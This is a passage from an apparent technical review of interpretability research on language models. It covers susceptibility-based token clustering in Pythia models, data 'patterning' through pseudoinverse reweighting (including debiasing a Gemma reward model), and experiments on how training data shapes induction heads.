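*Towards Spectroscopy* applies this idea to Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model. The researchers took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 Pile sources, 780,000 in all, and calculated the susceptibilities of 32 components to each token. The shared response is weaker than in the smaller model, and the first direction accounts for 71% of the variance. The researchers removed this shared response before comparing tokens.

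They then built a network linking each token to the 45 others with the most similar responses. A good cluster has many links inside it and few leading out. Conductance is the share of a cluster's total link weight that leaves it. The algorithm starts from a random token, finds the group around it with the lowest conductance, sets that group aside and repeats. It rejects very small groups and parts of the dense central mass.

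This produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each, and roughly a third of the sample belongs to none of them. A language model wrote the labels, and the researchers checked them against 30 tokens from each of twelve clusters. In seven of these clusters, more than 90% of the tokens fitted the label, and only one cluster fell below 75%.

The clusters don't simply sort tokens by spelling. The same token can belong to different clusters depending on its use:

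| Token | One use | Another use |
|---|---|---|
| * | Multiplication | Emphasis in formatted text |
| ( | Before a function's argument | Before a list label, as in "(a)" |
| / | Fraction | Date or file path |
| $ | Start of a formula in LaTeX | End of a formula in LaTeX |

Different tokens with the same function can also share a cluster. One cluster contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains variable names that follow a multiplication sign.

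As an outside check, the researchers compared the clusters with SAE features from Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. They counted a match if a feature was unusually active, relative to nearby tokens, on at least 80% of a cluster's sampled examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match, and nearly all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of examples from other clusters. So two very different methods find some of the same structure. But clusters built around a single token pass this test most easily, because they only need a feature that detects that token.

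The researchers also tested whether the loss matters to the result by repeating the calculation with plain random noise around the trained weights, so that the samples no longer favoured low loss. They found 288 clusters, which were smaller and less varied, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. Sampling with the loss therefore adds information. But the noise still produced more than half as many clusters as sampling with the loss, so some of the structure comes from how tokens respond to any disturbance of the weights.

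### Larger Pythia models

The researchers also measured how well the clusters from Pythia-14M held together in larger models. In every model up to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters' conductance was well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens. This is good evidence that the larger models also respond similarly to the tokens within each cluster, although random groups are a weak control and groups matched on the final token would be a stricter one.

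Looking for new clusters in the larger models was less successful:

| Parameters | Clusters | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the decline probably reflects a limit of the method. The researchers suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to many modes become hard to tell apart. Most clusters in the larger models matched patterns already found in Pythia-14M, so the method has not yet shown what else the larger models learn.

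### Genres or finer patterns?

Some clusters seem specific to one source. One consists of commas after "ECT" in the address lists of Enron emails, and another of the word "Invention" after "Field of the" in patents. More than a hundred of the 510 labels mention DM Mathematics, a collection of machine-generated problems with rigid wording. This count overstates its importance to the model, because the researchers sampled every source equally. DM Mathematics made up one in thirteen of the sampled tokens but is one of the smaller sources in the Pile.

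Even these clusters are much narrower than a genre. The mathematics problems split into many groups, including variable names, exponents and answer options, and no cluster label describes a whole genre. Other clusters span genres. LaTeX commands from arXiv papers cluster with those from Stack Exchange, and HTML tags from GitHub cluster with those from Stack Exchange. A cluster of 7,071 prepositions is not labeled with any particular source.

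The results for the smaller model look similar. Baker and colleagues listed the tokens with the most extreme susceptibilities for selected heads, and the "://" in web addresses has some of the highest values in emails, code, biomedical articles, court opinions and Wikipedia. In Hacker News posts, induction head 1:7 has positive values for slashes in web addresses and negative ones for slashes between alternatives, as in "saving/committing". In court opinions, the tokens with the most negative values include hyphens that split words across lines and full stops in abbreviations such as "Sup. Ct". Legal text appears to be distinctive for these heads because of its layout and citation style, and there is no sign that they respond to legal reasoning.

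The evidence therefore favours finer patterns that some genres contain more often. Counting each cluster's tokens by source, or testing whether the same pattern produces the same response in different genres, would strengthen it. The method is also biased towards this answer because it examines one next token at a time in small models. A component that responds to the purpose of a whole document, such as persuading or instructing, might have only a faint effect on any single token.

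### How the heads grow apart during training

Susceptibilities build on earlier work by Wang, Hoogland and co-workers (2024), who studied the same two-layer model with refined local learning coefficients. To refine the coefficients, they let only one head's weights vary, measured the loss on only one kind of text, or did both. By tracking these coefficients through training, they found that heads with different functions gradually became distinct, and they identified the multigram heads.

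Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used susceptibilities to track how attention heads' responses to individual tokens changed during training. They used the 16 heads' responses to each token as its coordinates, then mapped the tokens with UMAP, which keeps similar points close together but can distort larger distances. At step 900, a single direction accounted for 98.81% of the variance in the responses, and tokens of different kinds were mixed together. By step 49,900, that share had fallen to 95.19%. The heads' responses had become more distinct but were still mostly shared.

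Word starts and word endings had moved towards opposite ends of the map by step 9,000. Repeated pairs separated from other tokens between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads' prefix-matching scores changed most. Over this interval, the second direction's share of the variance among repeated pairs rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The maps from four random seeds looked very similar, although the heads performing each function differed between seeds.

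The maps also showed a separate group that Wang and colleagues had not been looking for, made up of spaces that follow other spaces. They call it the "spacing fin". Tokens further along the fin tend to have more spaces before them, so the model seems to keep some count of consecutive spaces. The researchers do not know how it does this, and the response appears to involve many heads. Code is an obvious candidate for the source, since spacing tokens are the most common kind in GitHub text. The tokenizer matters too, because it often treats a space as a separate token, and other tokenizers might not produce a fin.

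### Influence that changes sign

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses the Bayesian influence function, which is minus the covariance of two losses, to explain why a text's influence can change sign as a model learns. Suppose the local posterior is split between an old solution and a new one, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The split adds this term to the covariance of the losses on texts A and B:

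p(1 − p) × (change in A's loss) × (change in B's loss)

Here "change" means the difference between the average losses under the two solutions. Suppose moving to the new solution lowers the loss on A by 2 and the loss on B by 1. Halfway through the transition, when each solution has half the probability, the extra covariance is 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, which makes A more helpful to B. If B's loss rises by 1 instead, the extra covariance is −0.5 and A becomes more harmful to B. Once the new solution has 99% of the probability, the magnitude falls to about 0.02. Influence can therefore peak during a transition and change sign.

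The researchers tested this on a small linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. The "dog" example helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hindered it once the network began separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern. In another test, they removed examples only for short periods, and the effect was largest when the removal coincided with the predicted peak in influence.

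Researchers measured influence between classes of tokens in Pythia models. The influence of repeated pairs on one another started growing after about 128 steps, grew for roughly the next 30,000 steps and then declined. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but this relationship soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish them. The researchers also gave repeated pairs extra weight at different times. This sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more when done as the heads started to form than when done earlier.

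These results make a single number per cell harder to defend, because a genre may help a component early in training and hinder it later, and a total over the whole run could hide both effects. The Pythia experiments measured influence between kinds of token, so they don't show which genres have such reversals or which heads are responsible.

### What remains correlational

Snikkers and colleagues ran the clearest test so far against a known structure. In their work on Turing machines, they used susceptibilities to recover a known difference between small automata, but they had proved in advance which pattern to look for. In language models, the induction circuit comes closest to such a test. There is no equivalent proof or independently known answer for the clusters or the spacing fin.

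Agreement with a known circuit also does not establish how the circuit originated. The second direction shows that the induction circuit and repeated pairs belong together in the trained model, but not that repeated pairs in code, or in any other genre, produced the circuit. The maps of training show when responses change, but every genre is present throughout, so timing alone cannot separate their contributions. The experiment with extra weight on repeated pairs does provide causal evidence, but only about one pattern and how fast the heads form.

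The result for spaces suggests a similar test for code as a genre. A researcher could train the two-layer model on the usual mixture, but with each run of spaces in the code collapsed to a single space, then compare head 0:1 and the spacing fin with those in the original model. If both changed in about the same way as they would without any code, indentation would be the part of code that mattered for them. The model has only 3 million parameters, so repeating the training with several seeds would take little compute.

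## Choosing training data with susceptibilities

Removing long runs of spaces from the training text also breaks up the spacing fin. George Wang and Daniel Murfet showed this in *Patterning* (January 2026) by collapsing every run of spaces in the corpus, in prose as well as code, and retraining the two-layer model. On the new map of token responses, the tokens from the fin had moved to one end and lost most of their ordering. To create a new fin, the researchers replaced half of the closing curly brackets with strings of 1 to 50 such brackets. The retrained model's map then had a fin ordered by the number of preceding brackets, and the model's loss on the original text was almost unchanged.

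The researchers designed both changes by looking at the map. Their main proposal, which they call patterning, is to use susceptibilities to calculate how to change the data.

### Inverting the response matrix

A susceptibility is the rate at which a measurement of one component changes as the data shift. Let μ be the list of these measurements, one per component, and let h be the extra share of the corpus given to each kind of text. For a small change dh,

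dμ = χ dh

Here χ is the response matrix of Baker and colleagues, with a row for each component and a column for each kind of text, leaving out a constant factor. A developer who wants a particular internal change has to solve the equation for dh. The patterning solution is

dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of χ. An ordinary inverse usually doesn't exist, because there are far more kinds of text than components and many changes to the data would have the same effect. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest one, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares. Suppose a component has a coupling of 3 to code and 4 to court opinions, and the aim is to raise its measurement by 1. Adding 0.33 of code would do it, as would 0.25 of court opinions. The pseudoinverse gives 0.12 of code and 0.16 of court opinions, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

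The size of the answer depends heavily on the couplings. Take two components, each of which responds to only one kind of text:

| Component | Responds to | Coupling | Wanted change | Data shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Code | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | Court opinions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Moving component A means replacing 5% of the corpus with extra code, while moving component B by the same amount means replacing all of it with court opinions. No mixture can do both, because the shares would add up to 105%. Replacing the whole corpus is also far too large a change for an equation that describes small ones, since a model trained only on court opinions would have different couplings from the ones the researcher measured.

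Elliott and Murfet point out that weak couplings also magnify measurement error. If each coupling in the table could be wrong by 0.05, the shift for component A would stay between 0.049 and 0.051, but the shift for component B could be anywhere from 0.67 to 2. Their remedy is ridge regularisation, which replaces division by a coupling σ with multiplication by σ/(σ² + λ). With λ = 0.01, the shift for component A stays at about 0.05 and the shift for component B falls to 0.5, but the equation then predicts only half the wanted change in component B.

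In a real model, every component responds to many kinds of text, so the matrix isn't diagonal. A singular value decomposition splits it into independent pairs. Each pair links a pattern in the data to a pattern across the components, with a single coupling strength. In the two-layer model, for example, the second pair links repeated sequences to the induction circuit, so a researcher can change that circuit by changing the weight of repeated sequences in the training data.

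### Changes that no reweighting can produce

If two heads respond identically to every kind of text, then to first order, no change in the mixture can move one without the other. If the target is to raise one head's measurement by 1 and leave the other alone, the pseudoinverse gives the closest reachable result, which raises both by 0.5. If the target is to raise one and lower the other by the same amount, the closest result is no change.

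This problem is realistic because the heads in each layer of the two-layer model respond almost identically to most tokens. Separating heads within a layer is possible, but it depends on weak couplings and so requires large changes to the data.

It also matters whether a developer reweights whole sources or individual tokens. *Towards Spectroscopy* measured 32 components on text from 13 sources. The sources' shares must add up to one, so a developer can vary only 12 of them independently. Adjusting only these shares therefore leaves at least 20 independent directions of internal change unreachable, however accurate the susceptibilities are. Weighting individual tokens removes this limit, but it can't supply a pattern that the corpus lacks.

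### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet tested patterning by weighting individual tokens in the two-layer model. They measured the susceptibility of all 16 heads to each token and calculated the token's coefficient in the second direction. This coefficient is most negative for repeated sequences. In one biomedical abstract, rare biological terms have the most negative coefficients from their second appearance onwards.

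The researchers multiplied the loss on each token by a weight. Tokens with a coefficient below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment. Tokens with a positive coefficient kept their normal weight of 1, and those in between received an intermediate weight. A token with a weight of 0 stayed in the text, so the model could still use it as context but wasn't trained to predict it.

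They trained four models from different seeds at each setting, for around 20,000 steps. To save computation, they measured only enough text for about 4,000 steps and repeated it.

| Weight on the strongest induction tokens | Induction heads | Second direction's share of variance (one seed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost entirely prevented | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger | 2.88% |
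| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

The researchers judged the heads by their prefix-matching scores, which are not used to calculate susceptibilities. Using a separate measure matters because the equation controls an average rise in loss, and changing that average is not mathematically guaranteed to make a head perform its function better. The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern.

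The changes also had side effects. Models with a weight of 0 had the highest loss on the original text, as expected if they could not use repetition. But models with weights of 2 and 4 also had higher loss than the baseline, so strengthening the circuit made some other predictions worse. Suppressing induction tokens changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

The experiment doesn't show whether the susceptibilities were needed. None of the four settings masked an equal number of random tokens, or used a simple rule such as masking every token that completes a repeated pair. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* had already reported that extra weight on repeated pairs makes induction heads form sooner, so a simple rule might have worked just as well with far less compute. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes,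 or roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model.

### Why masking tokens did more than deleting samples

When Chen and colleagues masked whole samples in small Pythia models, the effect was much milder, and the induction heads formed late but caught up. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Token weights | Sample deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What lost its influence | Tokens that complete repetitions | Whole sequences of 2,048 tokens |
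| When | The whole run | A window of roughly 1,000 steps |
| Models | Two layers, 3 million parameters, no MLP layers | Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters |
| How researchers chose the text | Response of all the heads | Influence on one head |

Much of the gap probably arises because one method removes whole sequences while the other weights individual tokens. When a researcher deletes one sequence, the remaining sequences still repeat names and phrases, so a model can still lower its loss by copying. Token weights remove most of that benefit from every document at once. This would also explain why masking 95% of the samples didn't stop the heads from forming, since the other 5% still contained plenty of repetition.

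Duration could matter as much. In the smallest Pythia model, the deletions began after two billion tokens of ordinary training, whereas the token weights applied from the first step. The tokenizers also differ. The two-layer model's vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens splits rare words into several pieces, so each repeated word creates more repeated pairs.

The existing runs are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A useful experiment would apply the token weights for only 1,000 steps, or apply them throughout training in a Pythia model.

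The result with a weight of 0 is still the best evidence so far that any part of the training data is necessary for a component. However, it concerns a pattern that occurs in biomedical abstracts, code and court opinions. It also covers only 20,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for the original model, so it doesn't rule out the component forming much later.

### Choosing between two rules

The other experiment in *Patterning* was an attempt to control which of two algorithms a model learns. Li and co-workers designed the task, which is to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as valid or invalid. Under the nested rule, a string is valid if every parenthesis has a properly placed partner, as in "(())". Under the equal-count rule, it is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, in any order.

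The training data leave out every string for which the two rules give different labels, such as "))((", so a model can label all the training examples correctly with either rule. The test uses these omitted strings. They are all invalid, so a model that follows the nested rule scores close to 1 and one that follows the equal-count rule scores close to 0.

Here the researchers measured the local learning coefficient of the whole model at each solution, rather than measuring each component. In Bayesian theory, if two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient has the higher posterior probability. To leading order, a difference of Δλ changes the odds by a factor of n^Δλ, where n is the number of examples. With 200,000 examples, a difference of one half makes the solution with the lower coefficient about 450 times as likely. The researchers therefore aimed to find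 examples that would raise the unwanted rule's coefficient more than the wanted rule's. If the two rows of the response matrix are uncorrelated and equally large, the pseudoinverse weights each example by the difference between its two susceptibilities.

The researchers measured 1,024 strings in existing models that followed one rule or the other, then looked for a description of the most extreme ones. Two types stood out:

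- "Almost nested" strings would be valid if not for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They should complicate the nested rule and so favour equal-count.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other. Read from left to right, the closing parentheses are ahead for at least as many steps as the opening ones. They should complicate the equal-count rule and so favour nested.

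The researchers generated thousands of new strings of each type and used them to replace some of the 100,000 invalid examples in the training set. They then trained 100 models on each version, using ten seeds and ten orderings of the data.

| Training set | Invalid examples removed | Invalid examples added | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | 36,600 | Two copies of 18,300 strings | 0.004 |
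| Almost equal | 67,100 | Four copies of 19,000 strings | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the models in the predicted direction, and all 100 models trained on the almost-nested set followed the equal-count rule. The changes had this effect even though both rules give the same label to every added example.

The explanation held for only one of the two changes. When the researchers checked the coefficients in 15 existing models, they found that the almost-nested examples had raised the nested rule's coefficient and barely affected the equal-count rule's, as planned. The almost-equal examples were meant to raise the equal-count rule's coefficient, but they lowered both, and the nested rule's fell much further. The nested rule still became simpler by comparison, so the change worked, but not in the way the researchers had intended.

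Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation had reached its limits. The size of the change supports this explanation, since only about 0.5% of randomly generated strings are almost nested, but such strings made up more than a third of the invalid examples in the altered set.

A simpler possible explanation for both results is that each set of strings gave the models more practice with one of the rules. An almost-nested string goes wrong only at the end, so a model can reject it by checking the final count. In an almost-equal string, the final count is off by only two, but for much of the string there have been more closing parentheses than opening ones, which violates the nested rule. This explanation is compatible with the theory about learning coefficients but does not require it. The susceptibilities did help the researchers find the strings, which is useful whichever explanation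 is right.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) also tests such predictions, using a transformer with 15 million parameters trained to generate grids in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. From the susceptibilities, the researchers predicted that the model would learn about paths more readily from sparsely filled grids. It learned to produce connected paths sooner when retrained on mostly sparse grids and later when retrained on mostly dense ones. The researchers did not use the pseudoinverse, and they measured losses rather than properties of components.

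### Debiasing a reward model

The largest application so far is *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), which concerns a reward model. A reward model scores responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce higher-scoring ones. It learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. That response is often longer or more elaborately formatted, so the model tends to reward length and formatting even when they don't improve the response.

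The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, on 74,508 such pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts with correct and incorrect responses in several styles. In its Easy comparisons, the correct response is longer or more formatted than the incorrect one. In the Hard comparisons, the incorrect response is longer or more formatted, and in the Normal comparisons both responses have the same style.

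The response matrix had three rows, one for the loss on each set of comparisons, and a column for each training pair. The researchers aimed to raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Normal and Hard ones, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. The pseudoinverse gave a weight for every pair. About 5.3% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the labels "better" and "worse" for those pairs. A second version of the experiment split the losses further by subject, which gave 15 rows.

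| Accuracy (mean of five seeds) | Original weights | Three-row target | Fifteen-row target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The gain on Hard comparisons was 14.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2, which is well outside the variation between seeds. Unlike the induction experiment, this one included a simple rule as a control. Weighting the pairs by length alone did much worse, so the susceptibilities contributed something that length did not.

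The evidence for a general improvement is weaker. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test. Accuracy fell on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that the researchers also consulted when choosing their settings.

The three-row target seriously reduced accuracy in one area, prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer these prompts. On the Easy version of these comparisons, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Restoring it to 1 reversed about two-thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons.

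The weights also worked in related models without new measurements. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different family. Reusing the weights would save a lot of computation, since the original measurements took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

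*Patterning in Practice* uses the same mathematics as the induction experiment but targets the model's outputs. Every row of its matrix is a loss on benchmark questions, and none refers to a head or any other component. The results show that the pseudoinverse can produce useful weights for fine-tuning data at a realistic scale. It is unknown whether the reweighting removed an internal mechanism that detects length or left it in place and changed how the model uses it.

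### Far outside the linear range

The reward-model experiment also shows how loosely researchers apply the equation. The equation predicts that the Easy loss will rise by about 2, while a reward model that guesses at random has a loss of about 0.69. The researchers acknowledge that they were working well outside the range where the linear approximation is reliable. In their view, the theory gives the direction of the change, and the experiment shows that this direction is useful at full strength.

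They chose the strength by trying several values, as Wang and Murfet did with their token weights. In practice, patterning ranks training examples by their expected effect, and the researcher finds the right strength by retraining. This is still valuable, but it falls well short of calculating the exact data needed for a specified internal change.

### Whether responses repeat when training continues

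In a November 2026 paper, Truong notes that the susceptibility framework doesn't address the basic question of whether a model responds to the same intervention in the same way when training continues several times from the same checkpoint. If the model's response varies between runs, there is no stable response for a susceptibility to predict.

Truong's weight-decay experiment, described earlier, used 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs. Training was continued from each checkpoint three times with the raised weight decay and three times without it. The reproducibility score is the share of the variance in responses that comes from differences between checkpoints rather than between repeated continuations of the same checkpoint. A score of 1 would mean that repeated continuations of a checkpoint always give the same response.

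| Steps after the checkpoint | Reproducibility |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.53 |

The results are therefore encouraging over short periods of training but much less so over longer ones, because random differences between continuations build up. Some of the patterning experiments retrain for far more than 2,000 steps, so a prediction for any single run may be poor even if the prediction for the average over many runs is accurate.

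Truong also questions whether measurements from one run apply to another. Fifteen summaries of a checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients helped predict how it would respond compared with other checkpoints in the same run. Truong then used the summaries to find checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike, and compared the results with placebo versions in which the informative part was shuffled between runs. The real summaries improved the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of the placebos did at least as well. The test could reliably detect only a signal nearly eight times as strong as the one in the real summaries, so a weaker relationship between runs remains possible.

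This is a challenge for patterning, which uses susceptibilities measured in one model to train others from scratch. But the experiment does not test patterning directly, because none of the 15 summaries was a susceptibility and Truong changed the weight decay rather than the data. The retraining results also show that some of what susceptibilities measure is common to different runs. Token weights from one model controlled induction heads in models with four new seeds, and the weights for the reward model worked across five seeds and two other sizes of Gemma.

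The retraining results can't show whether the predicted amount of change is right, because the researchers tuned the strength of each intervention. Repeating Truong's design with data shifts of 1%, 2% and 4% would test this. If the linear equation holds, the average response should double each time the shift doubles and match the size the susceptibilities predict.

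## Changing the training data and inspecting the circuits

Patterning requires many measurements on a trained model before anyone changes its data. A researcher who already suspects that some property of text matters can skip those measurements, make text with that property, train a model on it and inspect what forms. Each condition requires its own training run, so the models are usually small. But a model can train on the altered text from its first step, so researchers can test whether a property is necessary.

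### Rare items that come in clusters

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why transformers learn to use context when nobody trains them specifically to do so. They used images, which let them closely control the statistics of the data. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

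In a "bursty" sequence, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could either copy its label from the sequence or recall it from its weights. The other sequences contained randomly selected characters, so the model usually had to recall the label. To test copying, the researchers used characters the model had never seen and reassigned the labels at random in every sequence. To test recall, they used familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

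Increasing the share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened recall, as did increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. With more characters, each one appears less often and its label takes longer to memorise, but copying works equally well for rare and common characters. Most models became good at one strategy at the expense of the other. Models managed both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly like words in natural languages. The architecture also matters, since recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance at in-context learning on the same data.

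Code and court opinions contain many such items. A variable name or a defendant's surname, for example, is rare in the corpus but frequent within one document. However, Chan and colleagues tested what the models could do but didn't check which attention heads they contained, so the experiment links these statistics to an ability but not yet to a component.

### A threshold for repeated pairs

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the heads themselves. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the number of sequences in a batch (B) and the number of tokens in a sequence (C). Together with larger models, including Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters, the results fitted one formula:

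tokens before induction heads start to form ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 820 million, or 390 steps. The formula marks the point where the prefix-matching score starts to rise, so its figure for Pythia is earlier than the two billion tokens or more that other studies give. Model size made no significant difference. Batch size and sequence length alone account for the 18-fold difference between the two token counts, so anyone comparing when heads form on two corpora needs to keep both the same.

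The researchers selected web text so that more or fewer sequences contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the heads strengthen faster and end up stronger, but it had no significant effect on when they began to form. Chen and colleagues' finding that repetitive text makes the heads form sooner may therefore reflect faster growth after the heads have begun to form, which would also raise the prefix-matching score at any given step.

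Aoyama and colleagues then generated text from the pair statistics of real web pages while fixing two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat a token from earlier in the sequence, as the second "cat" does in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Reliability is how often the token after the repeat is also the same as before, which here would be "sat". They trained 60 models on different combinations and found a boundary below which induction heads did not form. Their fitted formula puts it at

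reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Share of tokens that repeat an earlier one | Reliability at which the predicted prefix-matching score is one half |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.20 |

Weaker heads still formed slightly below these values. Reliability matters more than frequency. Heads formed when 10% of tokens were repeats with a reliability of 0.3, but not when 30% were repeats with a reliability of 0.1, even though completed pairs made up 3% of the tokens in both cases. This makes sense because copying what followed last time does little to lower the loss if the copied token is usually wrong.

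When the process generating entirely artificial text chose each token independently of the one before, no head got a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Other measures did detect some copying. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when some tokens were much more common than others, as words are, and tokens fell into categories with similar successors. These two properties made no difference far from the boundary.

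Because these models trained on the altered text from the start, the result is good evidence that induction heads need reliable repetition to form, at least in two-layer models trained over a billion tokens. It agrees with Wang and Murfet's finding that giving zero weight to repeated sequences almost entirely prevents the heads from forming. Ordinary text meets this requirement easily. On unaltered web text, induction heads failed to form only when sequences were 16 tokens or shorter. A researcher could calculate frequency and reliability for every source in the Pile without training anything, but the boundary was measured on sequences of 64 tokens and would have to be measured again for longer ones.

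### Adding copying snippets to the Pile

If repetition builds induction heads, and induction heads support in-context learning, then adding pure repetition to pretraining should improve in-context learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters trained on the Pile. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts snippets between the natural sequences, each consisting of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet precedes about half of the natural sequences, and this share falls steadily to zero by the end. Some models received snippets with the second copy reversed, and others received an even mix of both kinds. All models of a given size used the same amount of compute, so the snippets displaced some natural text.

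At the two smaller sizes, models trained with copying snippets had strong induction heads two or three layers closer to the input, but in-context learning barely changed. At 0.5 billion parameters, the average score on 14 standard benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt was 23.9 with the snippets and 23.6 without. The models were also about equal on 19 simpler tests, such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item in a series.

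At 1 billion parameters, the largest size, the model trained only on natural text was clearly the best on the 19 simpler tests. It also had higher early peaks of induction activity than any model trained with snippets, and 12 of its strongest heads had positive induction scores, compared with 6 for the model with copying snippets. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably increased induction activity without consistently improving in-context learning. Their measurements support this at the smaller sizes, but at the largest size the snippets did not increase induction activity by these measures. The model with more induction activity also did better, as one would expect if induction activity and in-context learning rise together.

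The researchers also switched off the strongest induction heads in each layer of the finished models. The table gives the percentage change in the score on the 19 tests and, in brackets, the change from switching off the same number of random heads.

| Training data | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With copying snippets | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
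| With reversed snippets | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both kinds | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

Induction heads therefore contributed to performance in every model. The drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text, and Sabry and Belz infer that natural text makes a model rely on a few heads, while snippets make it rely on redundant ones. The evidence for this is mixed. At 0.5 billion parameters, subtracting the effect of removing random heads leaves a drop of 10.4 points for natural text and 14.1 points for copying snippets, which reverses the order. At the smallest size, removing random heads improved one model's score by 17%, so the measurements are noisy.

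Chen and colleagues found that induction heads and in-context learning rose together in small Pythia models. They measured in-context learning as the fall in loss over the course of a text while the heads were forming, whereas Sabry and Belz gave finished models tasks with worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt, in work that Aoyama and colleagues cite, attribute learning from worked examples to a separate set of heads. Stronger induction heads could therefore help a model predict repeated names without helping it much on tasks with worked examples.

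The copying snippets also displaced ordinary text, and the models trained with them were worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 25.8 with the snippets and 21.8 without at the smallest size, and 14.9 against 14.1 at the largest. Any benefit from better copying had to make up for this worse prediction.

The reversed snippets produced almost no backward copying. No head in any model scored above about 0.04 for it, so putting a clear pattern into the data does not guarantee a matching component. Backward-copying heads may have formed early and disappeared as the snippets faded out, but the researchers inspected only the final checkpoints, so they can't rule this out.

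### Transferring only attention or only MLP weights

Another way to use artificial text is to train on it first and move on to natural text afterwards. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, did this with procedural data, meaning sequences that a simple algorithm generates and that carry no facts about the world. Much of the same team continued the work in *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). Their tasks included:

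| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Repeat a sequence |
| Set | Copy a sequence but leave out repeated tokens |
| Union | Combine two sequences and leave out duplicates |
| Sort | Copy a sequence in ascending order |
| Stack | Follow a series of additions and removals, then list what remains |
| k-Dyck | Continue a string of nested brackets |
| k-Dyck Shuffle | Continue a string of brackets that all close but need not nest |
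| Rule 110 | Apply a fixed updating rule to a row of zeros and ones |

To find where the useful structure was, the researchers kept only the attention weights or only the MLP weights from this first stage, reset everything else to random values, and trained the whole model on a new task. If a model that keeps only its attention weights still learns the new task unusually well, those weights must contain something useful.

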